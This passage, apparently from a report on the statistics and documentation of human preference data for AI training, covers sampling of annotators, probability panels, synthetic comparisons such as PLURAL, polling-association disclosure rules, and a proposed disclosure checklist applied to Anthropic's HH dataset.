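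Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the options affect what a model can learn. They compared three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's opening prompts: ordinary responses from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from the same Llama model. They tried to train models towards each of the four values with each set. With the first two sets, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions only about half the time, as expected by chance. With the varied responses, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

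In these learning experiments, GPT-4o rather than people chose the response that better fitted the target value, and it also judged the trained models. In tests, its choices matched human labels on 86% of comparisons for the traditional–secular scale and 78% for the other scale. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison between candidate sets fair, but the trained models may partly have learned GPT-4o's tendencies. The experiments are good evidence that a lack of variety can block learning, but weaker evidence about how much a model would learn from people.

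Varied options can also distort the data. In the earlier example, 40% of a country's adults wanted a faith-based reply to a message about grief. Suppose the other 60% want a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, the data can't show what the 40% wanted. If one is faith-based and the other three are equally good secular replies, the secular vote splits and each secular reply gets 20%. Many developers would record the chosen response as beating each of the other three. For every 100 people, the faith-based reply then gets 120 wins from the 40 who chose it and 60 losses from the 60 who chose a secular reply. The faith-based reply wins two thirds of its comparisons even though most people would prefer any of the secular replies to it.

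### Which prompts people judge

The choice of prompts can affect results more than the choice of people. Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts, such as whether they concerned harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in PluriHarms ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Part of the difference comes from the study's design, since the prompts ranged from harmless to extreme. Still, more educated annotators gave lower harm ratings, so a pool with too many graduates could understate how harmful the public finds a prompt.

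Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they used a computer search to select a set of prompts in which about 64% fell in the middle of the harm scale. A developer therefore couldn't use the result to say how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

A small set of prompts also limits precision. The YouGov survey's 300,000 choices cover just 60 prompts. Suppose the share of people who prefer longer answers varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even if the 60 prompts were a random sample of what people ask, the standard error of the average share across all prompts would be 15/√60, or about 1.9 points. About 670 independent choices would give the same precision, and recruiting more people wouldn't improve it. Since the researchers picked the prompts by hand, the estimate may also be biased.

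### Checks to build into a dataset

Repeating questions is the cheapest way to check whether annotators choose consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person to judge individuals, but that is too few to distinguish mild preferences from random choices. Over 20 repeats, someone who chooses one option three times in four will agree with themselves about 12.5 times on average, and someone who chooses at random will do so about 10 times, with a standard deviation of about two in each case.

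Repeated comparisons work much better for measuring how consistent a whole pool of participants is than for measuring how consistent one person is. If 1,500 people each repeated one comparison and 70% made the same choice both times, the standard error would be only 1.2 percentage points. This approach would suit a dataset like PRISM, whose participants each made too few comparisons to repeat 20 of them.

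Rewording some prompts or questions shows whether the results depend on the phrasing. Showing different versions to different annotators requires no extra annotations, but someone has to write equivalent versions. Developers should also show the responses in random order to guard against careless clicks. Researchers can also repeat some items with the order changed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

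The same annotators often disagreed with one another about similarity of meaning, so people can give stable answers without agreeing with each other. Measuring this disagreement requires several annotators for each prompt. With only one annotator per prompt, as in HH and PRISM, a developer can't tell whether a surprising choice came from an unusual person or a divisive prompt.

An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the question, and testing statistically whether groups respond differently to particular items. Written explanations may also show when someone picked the least bad of four responses. Community Alignment's annotators gave them for 44% of their choices.

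## Designs that support a population claim, and uses that do not need one

The most direct way to learn which responses a country's adults prefer is to select adults at random and have them compare responses. A developer can do this through a probability panel, a standing group of people whom a survey company recruited at random. Cheaper designs use a small random sample to check or correct results from a large pool of volunteers. Many uses of preference data need no random sample, because they involve no claim about a population.

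### Comparisons by a probability panel

A survey company builds a panel by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random and inviting the people it reaches. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) describes GfK's KnowledgePanel, which recruits Americans both ways and gives internet access to members who have none. The company then draws a sample of members for each study. Nobody can join uninvited, which makes it harder for impostors to get in or hold several accounts.

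Most people ignore the invitation, though. Nandram and Rao (2023), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample*, warn that a probability sample with heavy nonresponse loses the structure that justifies its estimates. Bias depends on the ratio between groups' joining rates, so a low response rate doesn't cause bias by itself, but it does mean that a smaller gap between those rates can produce the same bias. Suppose half of a public prefers cautious answers and half prefers bold ones. If 3% of people join overall, 60% of the panel will prefer caution when the cautious group's joining rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than the other group's. If 60% join, the gap has to be 24 points.

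Probability panels still tend to be more accurate than opt-in samples, and in Pew's comparison they had less than half the average error. One likely reason is that interest in online surveys affects who accepts an invitation to a probability panel, but not who receives one.

Interest in AI can also affect who accepts an invitation that mentions AI. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a panel that combined human and AI respondents. Those who said they probably would had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.63 against 3.13 on the same scale), and were more likely to be men. These are stated intentions, but they suggest developers should use a panel whose members joined to take surveys in general.

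Pollsters already use such panels to study attitudes to AI. In February 2024, the Pew Research Center (2024) asked 10,133 members of its panel about ChatGPT, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Imagining the Digital Future (2025) screened 939 members of another panel to find 500 who had used language models. Weighting multiplied the variance by 1.37, so the sample of 500 gave about the same precision as 365 equally weighted people. Meta could have screened a panel in the same way to find generative AI users for Community Alignment.

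A poll can report a margin of error even if its respondents don't all come from a probability panel. The poll Swenson (2024) reported in *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* drew all 1,019 respondents from a probability panel and had a margin of 4 points. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) gives a margin of 3.4 points for 1,000 people, but its panel combines people recruited at random with others recruited through online targeting, so the margin depends on a model as well as on random selection.

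None of these polls asked people to compare responses. If 1,000 panel members each made 20 comparisons, a developer would have 20,000, about a twelfth of the Community Alignment dataset. That would be a small training set, but large enough to test a claim about the population. Suppose that judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, weighting reduces precision as much as it did in the Imagining the Digital Future survey, and everyone judges different prompts. The estimated share preferring model A would then have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, which accounts only for variance. A developer could therefore train on data from a cheap pool of participants and use a panel to check whether the public likes the result.

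### Combining 500 random respondents with 10,000 volunteers

Suppose a developer asks 500 randomly drawn adults and 10,000 volunteers which of two responses they prefer, and the public is evenly split. If everyone in the random sample replies, the estimate from that sample has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The volunteers' estimate has a standard error of only 0.5 points, but it also has a bias of b points.

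The developer can take a weighted average, giving the random sample a weight W and the volunteers 1 − W. If the two samples are independent, the expected squared error, in squared percentage points, is

5W² + (b² + 0.25)(1 − W)²,

where 5 and 0.25 are the two sampling variances. The best weight is W = (b² + 0.25) / (b² + 5.25), which moves towards the random sample as the bias grows. Kawano and colleagues review a method that works on this principle.

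The table shows the typical error of each approach. The random sample alone has an error of 2.2 points in every row.

| Volunteers' bias | Volunteers alone | Everyone counted equally | Best weight, bias known | Same formula, bias estimated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 point | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 points | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 points | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
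| 10 points | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Counting everyone equally lowers the total error only if the bias is below about 2.3 points. With a bias of 10 points, adding the volunteers more than quadruples the error.

If the developer knew the volunteers' bias, adding them with the best weight would never make the estimate worse. In practice, the developer has to estimate the bias from the gap between the two samples, and that gap has a standard error of 2.3 points. The last column shows the results when the observed gap replaces b in the formula. Adding the volunteers then helps if their true bias is below about three points, and otherwise makes the estimate slightly worse than using the random sample alone.

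Nandram and Rao instead discount the larger sample by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.05, 10,000 volunteers count as 500 people. This reduces the effect of bias but doesn't remove it, since a 10-point bias still shifts the combined estimate by 5 points. Kawano and colleagues tested a discount that grows as the two samples disagree more.

In their California simulation, volunteers were most useful when they were least biased. Each area had, on average, about 26 random respondents and 263 volunteers. Accounting for both bias and variance, the volunteers were equivalent to random samples of about 255, 64 and 7 people at the three levels of bias, from lowest to highest. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, in the estimated rates of public health coverage for the areas.

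| Method | Favourable | Typical | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model using the random sample only | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Both samples, volunteers weighted by demographics | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Both samples, volunteers discounted for disagreement | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Both samples, volunteers weighted by demographics and their answer | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The last method did best because it used people's health coverage to estimate how likely they were to volunteer, which requires asking about health coverage in both samples. At the extreme level of bias, its 95% intervals still contained the true value only 77% of the time, so they understated the method's error.

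This method would add little to an estimate of a single national percentage, because it adjusts the volunteers' figure towards the random sample's. It helps when the random sample is too small to show detail. A developer could use 500 randomly sampled respondents to set the estimate of overall support for a response, and 10,000 volunteers to estimate how support varies by region or age.

### Benchmark questions in the annotation task

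A developer can also ask annotators questions that the public has already answered in a survey. In Pew's 2024 survey, 23% of adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. If 80% of annotators had said so in the same month, the developer would have known that the pool had far too many ChatGPT users. But such figures go out of date quickly, and a difference in experience may or may not affect preferences.

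Comparisons from the annotation task make better benchmarks. Suppose a developer picks ten at random and has the 500 randomly sampled adults judge them too, and the volunteers' results differ from the random sample's by 6 points on a typical comparison. Sampling error alone would produce a typical difference of about 2.3 points, so the typical bias is √(6² − 2.3²), or about 5.5 points.

The developer can apply that figure to comparisons that only volunteers judged. If 60% of the volunteers prefer response A, the plausible range for the public is about 49% to 71%, whereas the usual interval for 10,000 people would be 59% to 61%. The wider range includes 50%, so it doesn't establish that a majority of the public prefers A. It also assumes that the benchmarks resemble the other comparisons, so the developer should choose the benchmarks at random. Ten benchmarks are enough for only a rough estimate,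 and this check would miss any bias that nonresponse causes in the random sample.

### Turning a values survey into comparisons

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from random respondents' answers to other questions. The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries between 2017 and 2022, mostly face to face. *PLURAL* describes the survey's samples, typically of at least 1,200 people per country, as nationally representative. The first release of PLURAL uses 100 people from each of 20 countries.

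The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people should behave or what they should aim for. For each person and group, they gave a language model the person's demographic details and answers. The model wrote five questions that the person might ask a chatbot, each with one response the person should prefer and one they shouldn't. The researchers then had the responses expanded to a chatbot's usual length. This yields at most 410,000 comparisons (2,000 people × 41 groups × 5 questions), although the paper reports roughly 500,000.

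None of the 2,000 people saw these comparisons. The choices are a language model's predictions, so PLURAL isn't preference data in the usual sense.

The synthetic responses do preserve some of the survey's information. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% from the synthetic responses, compared with 20% by chance. The variety of people within each country also stayed about the same. Of the 50 comparisons the researchers checked by hand, 98% agreed with the person's survey answers.

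The 78% may partly reflect what language models associate with each country, since the models were given each person's country of residence. A test on India suggests that the survey answers also contribute. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 PLURAL comparisons and another on a similar number that used invented Indian personas. They measured how far each model's answers were from India's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of managers' values. Training on PLURAL reduced the distance by 18%, while training on the personas reduced it by 7%.

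The conversion also loses information about how strongly people feel. The language model's instructions were to "take sides" and argue firmly for the person's answer, so a mild opinion can become a strong one. The scenario may also add details that would change the person's answer. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred response advises against it. Someone who disapproves of such strikes in general might make an exception for dangerous conditions, but the survey had no question about such exceptions.

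Training then removes most of the differences between countries. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five countries, and all five models moved closer to their country's GLOBE scores. But the models differed from each other only 18% as much as the countries did. A different training method raised this to 30%, so the method causes part of the loss.

The researchers also asked 176 Prolific members which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. The model trained on PLURAL beat the original 66% of the time overall, with clear wins in India and Japan but not in Brazil. The evaluators were an opt-in sample, and of the 68 in India, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Asking evaluators about their country rather than their own views reduces the effect of this imbalance, but it also measures their beliefs about their compatriots.

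The choice of 100 people per country rests on a simulation in which 99% of samples that size matched the country on sex, age and education within a set tolerance. The 99% applies to that match, not to estimates of people's values. When opinion is evenly split, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, and two countries have to differ by about 14 points before the gap is clear. A group that makes up 15% of a country has 15 people in the sample and a margin of 25 points. Writing more scenarios for the same people wouldn't reduce these margins. The survey already has 1,200 respondents, and using all of them would cut the national margin to about 3 points.

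PLURAL can therefore support rough claims about the values adults in a country reported. A claim about which chatbot responses they prefer needs another step, because people who believe children should be obedient may not want a chatbot to say so.

### What annotators are there to do

Many developers don't need to know what a population prefers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge, provide evidence about something, or have the authority to decide how a model should behave. The table lists Coyne's examples alongside the annotators each role requires.

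| Question | Role of annotators | Suitable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know those views well |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would |
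| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative group |

A random sample of adults would be a poor choice for checking dosages, since most of them don't know the answer. For questions about a community's views, Coyne considers a representative pool the default. Giving annotators the authority to decide requires more. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose claim to decide comes from being a random and representative part of the public. Removing annotators who disagree with the developer would destroy that claim. The developer also has to agree to be bound by the annotators' decisions.

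The election example is debatable, because the result is a matter of fact. Coyne gives it to the public on the grounds that the choice between answering and declining raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

Coyne leaves style mainly to designers, arguing that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. Since preference training now mostly governs style and similar qualities, much of it may need no population claim. A company that picks a cheerful tone because its designers like it has made a product decision, and it needs evidence about a population only if it says that the public prefers that tone.

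Finding failures doesn't require a representative pool either. If one annotator gets a model to give dangerous instructions, that shows the model can give them, whoever the annotator is. Coyne argues that variety among annotators matters more here than matching the population's proportions, because people often foresee harms to themselves that outsiders miss. But estimating how often a failure happens to users requires a sample of users and their prompts.

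Personalisation relies on one person's choices, so five hundred comparisons by the same user provide a lot of useful information, even though they reveal little about the public. The population's preferences matter again when a new user has no history and the model needs a default.

### Experiments that compare two conditions

Developers also run experiments, such as showing a warning about a chatbot's errors to a random half of a group and measuring whether it changes their trust in the chatbot. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so the difference in trust between them estimates the warning's effect on that group. If the effect is the same for everyone, the estimate also applies to people outside the group.

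Social scientists have repeated experiments from national samples on Mechanical Turk to test whether the results hold. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2018) compared 40 effects from 12 studies, most of which tried to change people's political attitudes. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction. Effect sizes in the original and Mechanical Turk samples had a correlation of 0.85. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues had earlier compared 20 experiments in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (2016) and found a correlation of 0.75.

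Coppock and colleagues then examined 27 pairs of studies to learn why the results matched. They estimated effects separately for groups such as women, conservatives and people over 60. The estimates from the two samples differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, but were never both significant with opposite signs. Within most studies, the effect was about the same for every group, which explains why the makeup of the sample mattered little.

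Results carry over less well when an effect varies between people. In 2014, Krupnikov and Levine chose treatments expected to affect groups differently, and the correlation between Mechanical Turk and YouGov results was only 0.41. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* found that weighting could recover average effects but not effects that differed between groups.

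Suppose a new feature raises satisfaction by 10 points among daily AI users and lowers it by 5 points among everyone else. The average effect is a gain of 4 points in a pool where 60% are daily users, but a loss of 2 points in a public where 20% are.

The replications also used Mechanical Turk around 2015. Many of its respondents now appear to use AI, so the same experiments might not replicate there, though they may still replicate on better platforms.

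This evidence doesn't carry over to ordinary preference data. Coppock and colleagues left out experiments used mainly for measurement, such as conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Those are the experiments most similar to a comparison between two responses. The share of annotators who prefer response A measures how common a preference is, not the effect of a treatment, even if the responses are shown in random order. A warning may affect most people in much the same way, but people's tastes in responses differ, so the share depends on who is asked.

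## What makers of preference data should disclose

Readers can't tell whether a published percentage comes from a random sample or from people who clicked on an advertisement unless whoever collected the answers explains how they did it. Associations of survey researchers therefore have disclosure rules, and several revised or added to their guidance in 2025 and 2026. They wrote this guidance for polls and market research, but most of it would work for preference data with small changes.

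### What AAPOR's members have to publish

AAPOR defines survey research as the systematic collection and analysis of information about people's attitudes or behaviour, a definition broad enough to include most preference data. Its code, which members amended in June 2026, requires them to limit their claims to what their sampling frames and methods support. They must also correct clients who distort their results, for example by presenting an opt-in sample as representative of a country.

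Members must publish most facts about a study when they release the results, where readers can find them without following a series of links. They must name the sponsor, define the population and give the exact wording of the questions. They must explicitly state whether the sample is probability, nonprobability, AI-generated or a mixture. They must also name the list or panel they used and its supplier, and describe eligibility rules, quotas, payments, weighting and quality checks.

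Under several of these rules, researchers who didn't weight their data, pay anyone or check for bad answers have to say so. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the researchers skipped a step or just didn't mention it.

For a probability sample, AAPOR requires members to report the margin of error and say whether it allows for the design effect. For a nonprobability sample, they may report a measure of precision only if they describe the model behind it, how they tested its assumptions and how they calculated the figure. Otherwise, they must state that they are giving no such measure and explain what this may mean for their conclusions. A developer with 1,500 volunteers couldn't report "plus or minus 2.5 points" on its own, because that figure doesn't account for selection bias.

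Many of the 2026 changes concern AI. Under the proposals, AAPOR members would have to report how many human responses lie behind an estimate and identify any AI-generated cases (AAPOR, 2026). The amended code also bars them from using the words "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. By this standard, the comparisons in PLURAL are AI-generated cases, even though a language model generated them from real people's survey answers. AAPOR has also dropped its fixed five-year review of the code so that it can respond to AI more quickly.

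Some details can wait until someone asks for them, and members then have 30 days to supply them. These include:

- how the panel recruits and keeps its members
- who was ineligible because of screening
- the figures needed to calculate a participation rate
- the unweighted number of people in each subgroup
- enough detail to reproduce any statistical model.

AAPOR also expects members to share a de-identified dataset so that others can check their claims, although they may hold it back for up to a year. The delay gives survey researchers time to publish first, but it suits preference data less well because a developer may have replaced the model trained on the data by then.

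The code has separate rules for human coders, who sort material into categories according to a scheme. Researchers must report how many coders they used and whether they measured agreement among the coders. If asked, they must also describe how the coders were trained. Contractors who apply a developer's guidelines are closer to coders than to survey respondents. A developer should therefore state whether annotators gave their own preferences or applied someone else's standard.

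### British, international and European rules

The *Objects And Rules* of the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, require reports of a member's poll to give the client, dates, method, sample size and "universe effectively represented", such as all adults or all voters. The company then has two working days to put its full tables, sampling procedures and weighting on its website. Two of the Council's other rules would be useful for preference data.

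Under one disclosure rule for polling, a company may keep a private poll confidential, but if the client publishes part of it, the company must release any findings that cast doubt on that part. If the same rule applied to preference data, a developer that announced that the public preferred its new model would have to release comparisons in which the model lost.

The other concerns uncertainty. Polls of voting intention must carry a statement that a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of lying within 4 points of the estimate, and a 2 in 3 chance of lying within 2 points. The Council took these figures from the polls' record at recent general elections, so they include bias as well as sampling error. Developers could build a similar record by repeatedly running benchmark comparisons with random samples.

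But the Council's rules would miss many claims about annotators. In 2017 the BBC hired the polling company ComRes to recruit a "representative" audience for an election debate, and the Conservative Party demanded details of the recruitment. The British Polling Council's *Findings in Respect of Complaints about Audience Recruitment* concluded that its rules didn't apply, because the exercise produced no published figures summarising the audience's views. A developer that trains a model on a "representative" pool of annotators and publishes no percentages is in much the same position. Rules for preference data would therefore have to cover claims about the pool itself.

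The Council also exempts a company that has no responsibility for a survey's design or analysis and weights the data only as the client instructs. A labelling company that only follows a developer's instructions might qualify. The code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a research industry association, closes this gap by placing duties on clients too. Its latest revision (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) requires researchers and clients to give the public enough information to assess published conclusions, in a form that ordinary people can understand. Researchers must also be open about gaps in population coverage and any biases they know of or suspect. But the code has no itemised list like AAPOR's, and it requires only that researchers supply further documentation "in a timely manner".

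The European Survey Research Association (ESRA) addressed its August 2026 statement mainly to journalists. The ESRA Committee (2026), in *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media*, objects that pollsters often defend poor work by calling it "representative", a word the committee considers "by no means a sufficient indicator of quality". It tells journalists to ask four questions before they report a survey:

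1. Who could have been included?
2. How did the researchers select people?
3. How many people did they invite?
4. How many took part?

If the company can't answer all four questions, the committee advises against reporting the results. The third question doesn't fit annotation platforms well, because people there often find tasks themselves without being invited. A developer could instead report how many members were eligible, as the PRISM paper does.

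ESRA is stricter than AAPOR about volunteer samples. It wants journalists to treat opt-in opinion polls with "the utmost skepticism" and rejects the argument that better statistical models make up for the lack of random selection. It makes exceptions for experiments and for groups that are very hard to sample at random, such as homeless people. Pew's comparison of six samples supports this position on average, but not for every question. Two of the opt-in samples were more accurate on turnout than the randomly recruited panels.

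### What the associations can enforce

| Body | Whom it can act against | Strongest measures |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR | Anyone, whether a member or not | Public censure; for members, loss of membership |
| British Polling Council | Its members | Expulsion |
| ESOMAR | Its members, and non-members when it thinks this necessary | Expulsion for at least three years, publication of the decision, a report to the authorities |
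| ESRA | Nobody, since its statement is advice | None |

AAPOR's published procedures allow a complaint against any person or organisation, but the penalty of losing membership applies only to members. ESOMAR's *Disciplinary Procedures* (2026) allow the association to ask a non-member to stop the conduct. If the non-member refuses, ESOMAR can publicise the case or notify the authorities. National associations normally deal with breaches in their own countries first.

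Enforcement can be slow. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* reports that AAPOR spent more than a year asking an American polling company for details of its sponsors, samples and response rates. The company eventually supplied some of these, and AAPOR found it in violation for withholding the rest. The head of AAPOR's standards committee stressed that the investigation had not examined the polls' quality or accuracy.

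The British Polling Council has a rule that pollsters must name their clients. In September 2026, Channel 4 News reported that the party Reform UK had commissioned three polls from JL Partners. The polls had reached newspapers without any mention of the party. The Council said this clearly broke its rule, according to Research Live's *News report on Reform donations prompts polling questions*. JL Partners replied that it had understood the payer to be a philanthropist's family office, and Reform denied wrongdoing.

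Monaghan (2026), in *Farage knows what a poll is worth*, wrote in late October that the British Polling Council still listed JL Partners as a member. She also relayed a POLITICO report of a leaked meeting in which the Council's president warned that a legal challenge to sanctions could put officers' homes at risk. This account is second-hand, but it fits the Council's own records. The Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) describe heavy demands on an organisation with "limited infrastructure", and its officers acknowledged that the rules had not kept up with events.

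None of these associations can force an AI developer to release anything, and hiring one of their members doesn't guarantee disclosure. YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, but the Council's rules cover only research in the United Kingdom, and YouGov's survey for the Community Alignment project did not include that country. Journals, conferences and customers may have more influence, because they can refuse to publish or buy work that lacks the information they need. ESRA asks journalists to apply similar pressure.

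### What AI developers publish now

AI researchers have proposed voluntary documentation for datasets. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman suggested data statements, which describe the people whose language is in a dataset and the demographics of those who annotated it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer questions such as who collected the data, how they were paid, and whether the items are a representative sample of some larger set. For preference data, a developer could answer that last question for the prompts and overlook the annotators.

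Companies also publish system cards, which describe a model's training and safety tests. In its May 2025 card for Claude 4, Anthropic said that it used data work platforms to find people who chose between responses, and that it expected those platforms to pay fairly. The card didn't give the number of workers or their countries. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, included questions about data workers' wages, locations and instructions. These questions mostly concerned working conditions, but the answers would also help readers judge a sample.

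The European Union requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template organises the summary by source, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and the template doesn't cover how a provider selected its annotators.

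Practice lags behind even these proposals. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model came with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. AAPOR's rules would require a pollster to disclose both figures.

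### A disclosure list for preference data

The first ten rows of the table adapt AAPOR's code, and the last five add facts that don't apply to ordinary polls or matter less for them.

| Item | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Population | The people and the prompts that any claim covers, or that there is no population claim |
| Responsibility | Who paid for the data, who collected it and when |
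| Sample type | Random, opt-in, AI-generated or mixed |
| Recruitment | Platform or labelling company, eligibility rules, languages, quotas and pay |
| Numbers | How many people took part, and how many choices came from people and from AI |
| Question | Exact wording, full instructions, order of responses and whether annotators could choose a tie |
| Quality checks | Each check, and how many people and comparisons it removed |
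| Population weights | Traits and sources of population figures, or that there were no weights |
| Precision | For an opt-in pool, the model behind any margin of error, or that there is no margin |
| On request, within 30 days | Participation rate, source of the panel, annotators' training, subgroup sizes and any statistical models |
| Judgments per annotator | The average, the spread and how similar one person's choices are |
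| Prompts | Who wrote them, how many were different, and whether their writers also judged the responses |
| Candidate responses | Which models wrote them, with what instructions, and how many each annotator saw |
| Aggregation | What happened to ties, disagreements and strength of preference |
| Use in training | Which comparisons the developer used, and how much each one counted |

Developers can summarize how many comparisons each annotator made without publishing anyone's individual record. They need only square each annotator's number of comparisons, add the squares, and report that sum divided by the total number of comparisons. A reader who knew this figure and the correlation between choices made by the same person could calculate an effective sample size that accounts only for variance. For HH, the reported figure would be about 5,490 if 20 of 115 people made 80% of the comparisons.

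The source of the prompts matters partly because people may judge answers to their own questions differently. Lambert says it is an open question whether prompt writers should also compare the responses, since they may reward answers that flatter them. In PRISM, the same people did both. If different people write the prompts and compare the responses, the developer needs to describe both groups.

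Candidate responses often come from the model being trained or a closely related one. This makes the data better for training but narrows the annotators' options. Lambert points out that the preferred response may be incorrect and only better than the alternatives shown.

Disclosing instructions matters more for preference data than for most polls. A poll question may be one sentence long, whereas labelling companies and their customers agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. A developer who publishes only the final question, such as "Which response is better?", omits most of what the annotators read. Developers can publish their instructions, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

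The last row is necessary because developers don't use everything they buy. Lambert describes labelling contracts that deliver data in weekly batches, with developers discarding more of the early data because of quality problems. Suppose women make 5,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and the developer discards the first 3,000, of which women made 2,100. Women made 2,900 of the remaining 7,000, or 41%. A demographic table covering all 10,000 comparisons would be accurate, but it would overstate women's share of the data that trained the model.

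### The list applied to Anthropic's HH dataset

HH is one of the best-known public preference datasets, and Bai and colleagues described its collection in some detail. The table fills in the items most relevant to a claim that the data represents a population.

| Item | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Population | No claim beyond people like the workers | Given |
| Sample type | Opt-in, from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Given |
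| Selection | American workers with a "master" qualification at first; researchers later favoured good writers | Given |
| Number of people | Surveys answered by 28 select and 115 other workers, but no total | **Missing** |
| Annotators' traits | Summaries of the survey answers, with no link to individual choices | Partial |
| Participation rate | No figure | **Missing** |
| Judgments per annotator | About 20 workers made some 80% of the early data | Partial |
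| Prompts | Workers wrote their own | Given |
| Candidate responses | Anthropic's own models, at several stages of training | Given |
| Question | Which response is more helpful or, in red-teaming, more harmful, on an eight-point scale | Given |
| Aggregation | One worker per comparison; the scale became a simple choice between two responses | Given |
| Strength of preference | The released files contain only the chosen and rejected responses | **Missing** |
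| Population weights | None reported | Unclear |

Without the number of people who made the comparisons, estimates of HH's effective sample size (accounting only for variance) differ by a factor of about four. Nobody outside Anthropic can narrow this range, because the released data doesn't show which comparisons came from the same person. Outsiders also can't weight the comparisons by age or education.

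The released files omit the original eight-point ratings, so a near tie looks the same as a strong preference. As Lambert notes, a scale with an even number of points has no option for a tie, so workers with no preference still had to pick a side. The original ratings might have shown many weak preferences near the middle.

These gaps would matter to anyone who used HH as evidence of what Americans want from a chatbot, though they don't undermine Bai and colleagues' own conclusions. PRISM would have fewer gaps because it links each rating to a participant and records that participant's traits.

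### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Detailed records can reveal who the annotators are. If PRISM's 12 participants in France were spread at random over six age bands and two genders, about five of them would be the only participant of their age band and gender. Someone who knew that a neighbour had taken part might then find the neighbour's conversations, which can also contain identifying details. AAPOR forbids its members to release information that could identify participants without the participants' permission, and since June 2026 it has required members to consider what readily available AI tools could infer.

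Annotators' privacy is a reason to withhold some individual records, but not facts about the pool as a whole. A developer can publish the number of annotators, their workloads and their ages in broad bands without identifying anyone. Researchers who need the individual choices could work with them under a confidentiality agreement. Removing all personal traits from the data would protect annotators better, but would also prevent anyone from weighting the data or checking whether groups disagree.

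Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some items than others. Prompts and instructions can reveal what a company is building, while the age distribution of its annotators reveals little to competitors. One compromise, based on the British Polling Council's rule on private polls, would let developers keep their data confidential as long as they made no public claim based on it. A company that advertised its model as reflecting the preferences of British adults would then have to publish its evidence, including the instructions.

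Lambert reports that labelling companies' default contracts often forbid customers from releasing the data, so a developer who wants to publish it has to negotiate before signing. The developer may also not know where the labelling company found its annotators. AAPOR sensibly requires researchers to state when a supplier didn't provide such information.

Most of these disclosures should cost little, because a developer or its labelling company needs the same facts to pay people and train the model. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000, so documentation that took $10,000 of staff time would add 2%. In The House's *The cost of concealment* (2026), Alastair McCapra, who heads a public relations institute, argues that naming a poll's client, dates, sample size and method is "not onerous". The list for preference data is much longer, and some items, such as preparing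 individual records for release, would cost more. Developers could start by disclosing how many people took part, how they were recruited and how many judgments each made.

### Disclosure and quality

A developer could complete the disclosure list and still have a badly biased pool. The British Polling Council forbids members to present their membership as a badge of quality, and its *Making A Complaint* explains that the Council doesn't police sampling or question wording. A completed disclosure list could mislead people in the same way if developers advertised it as a certificate.

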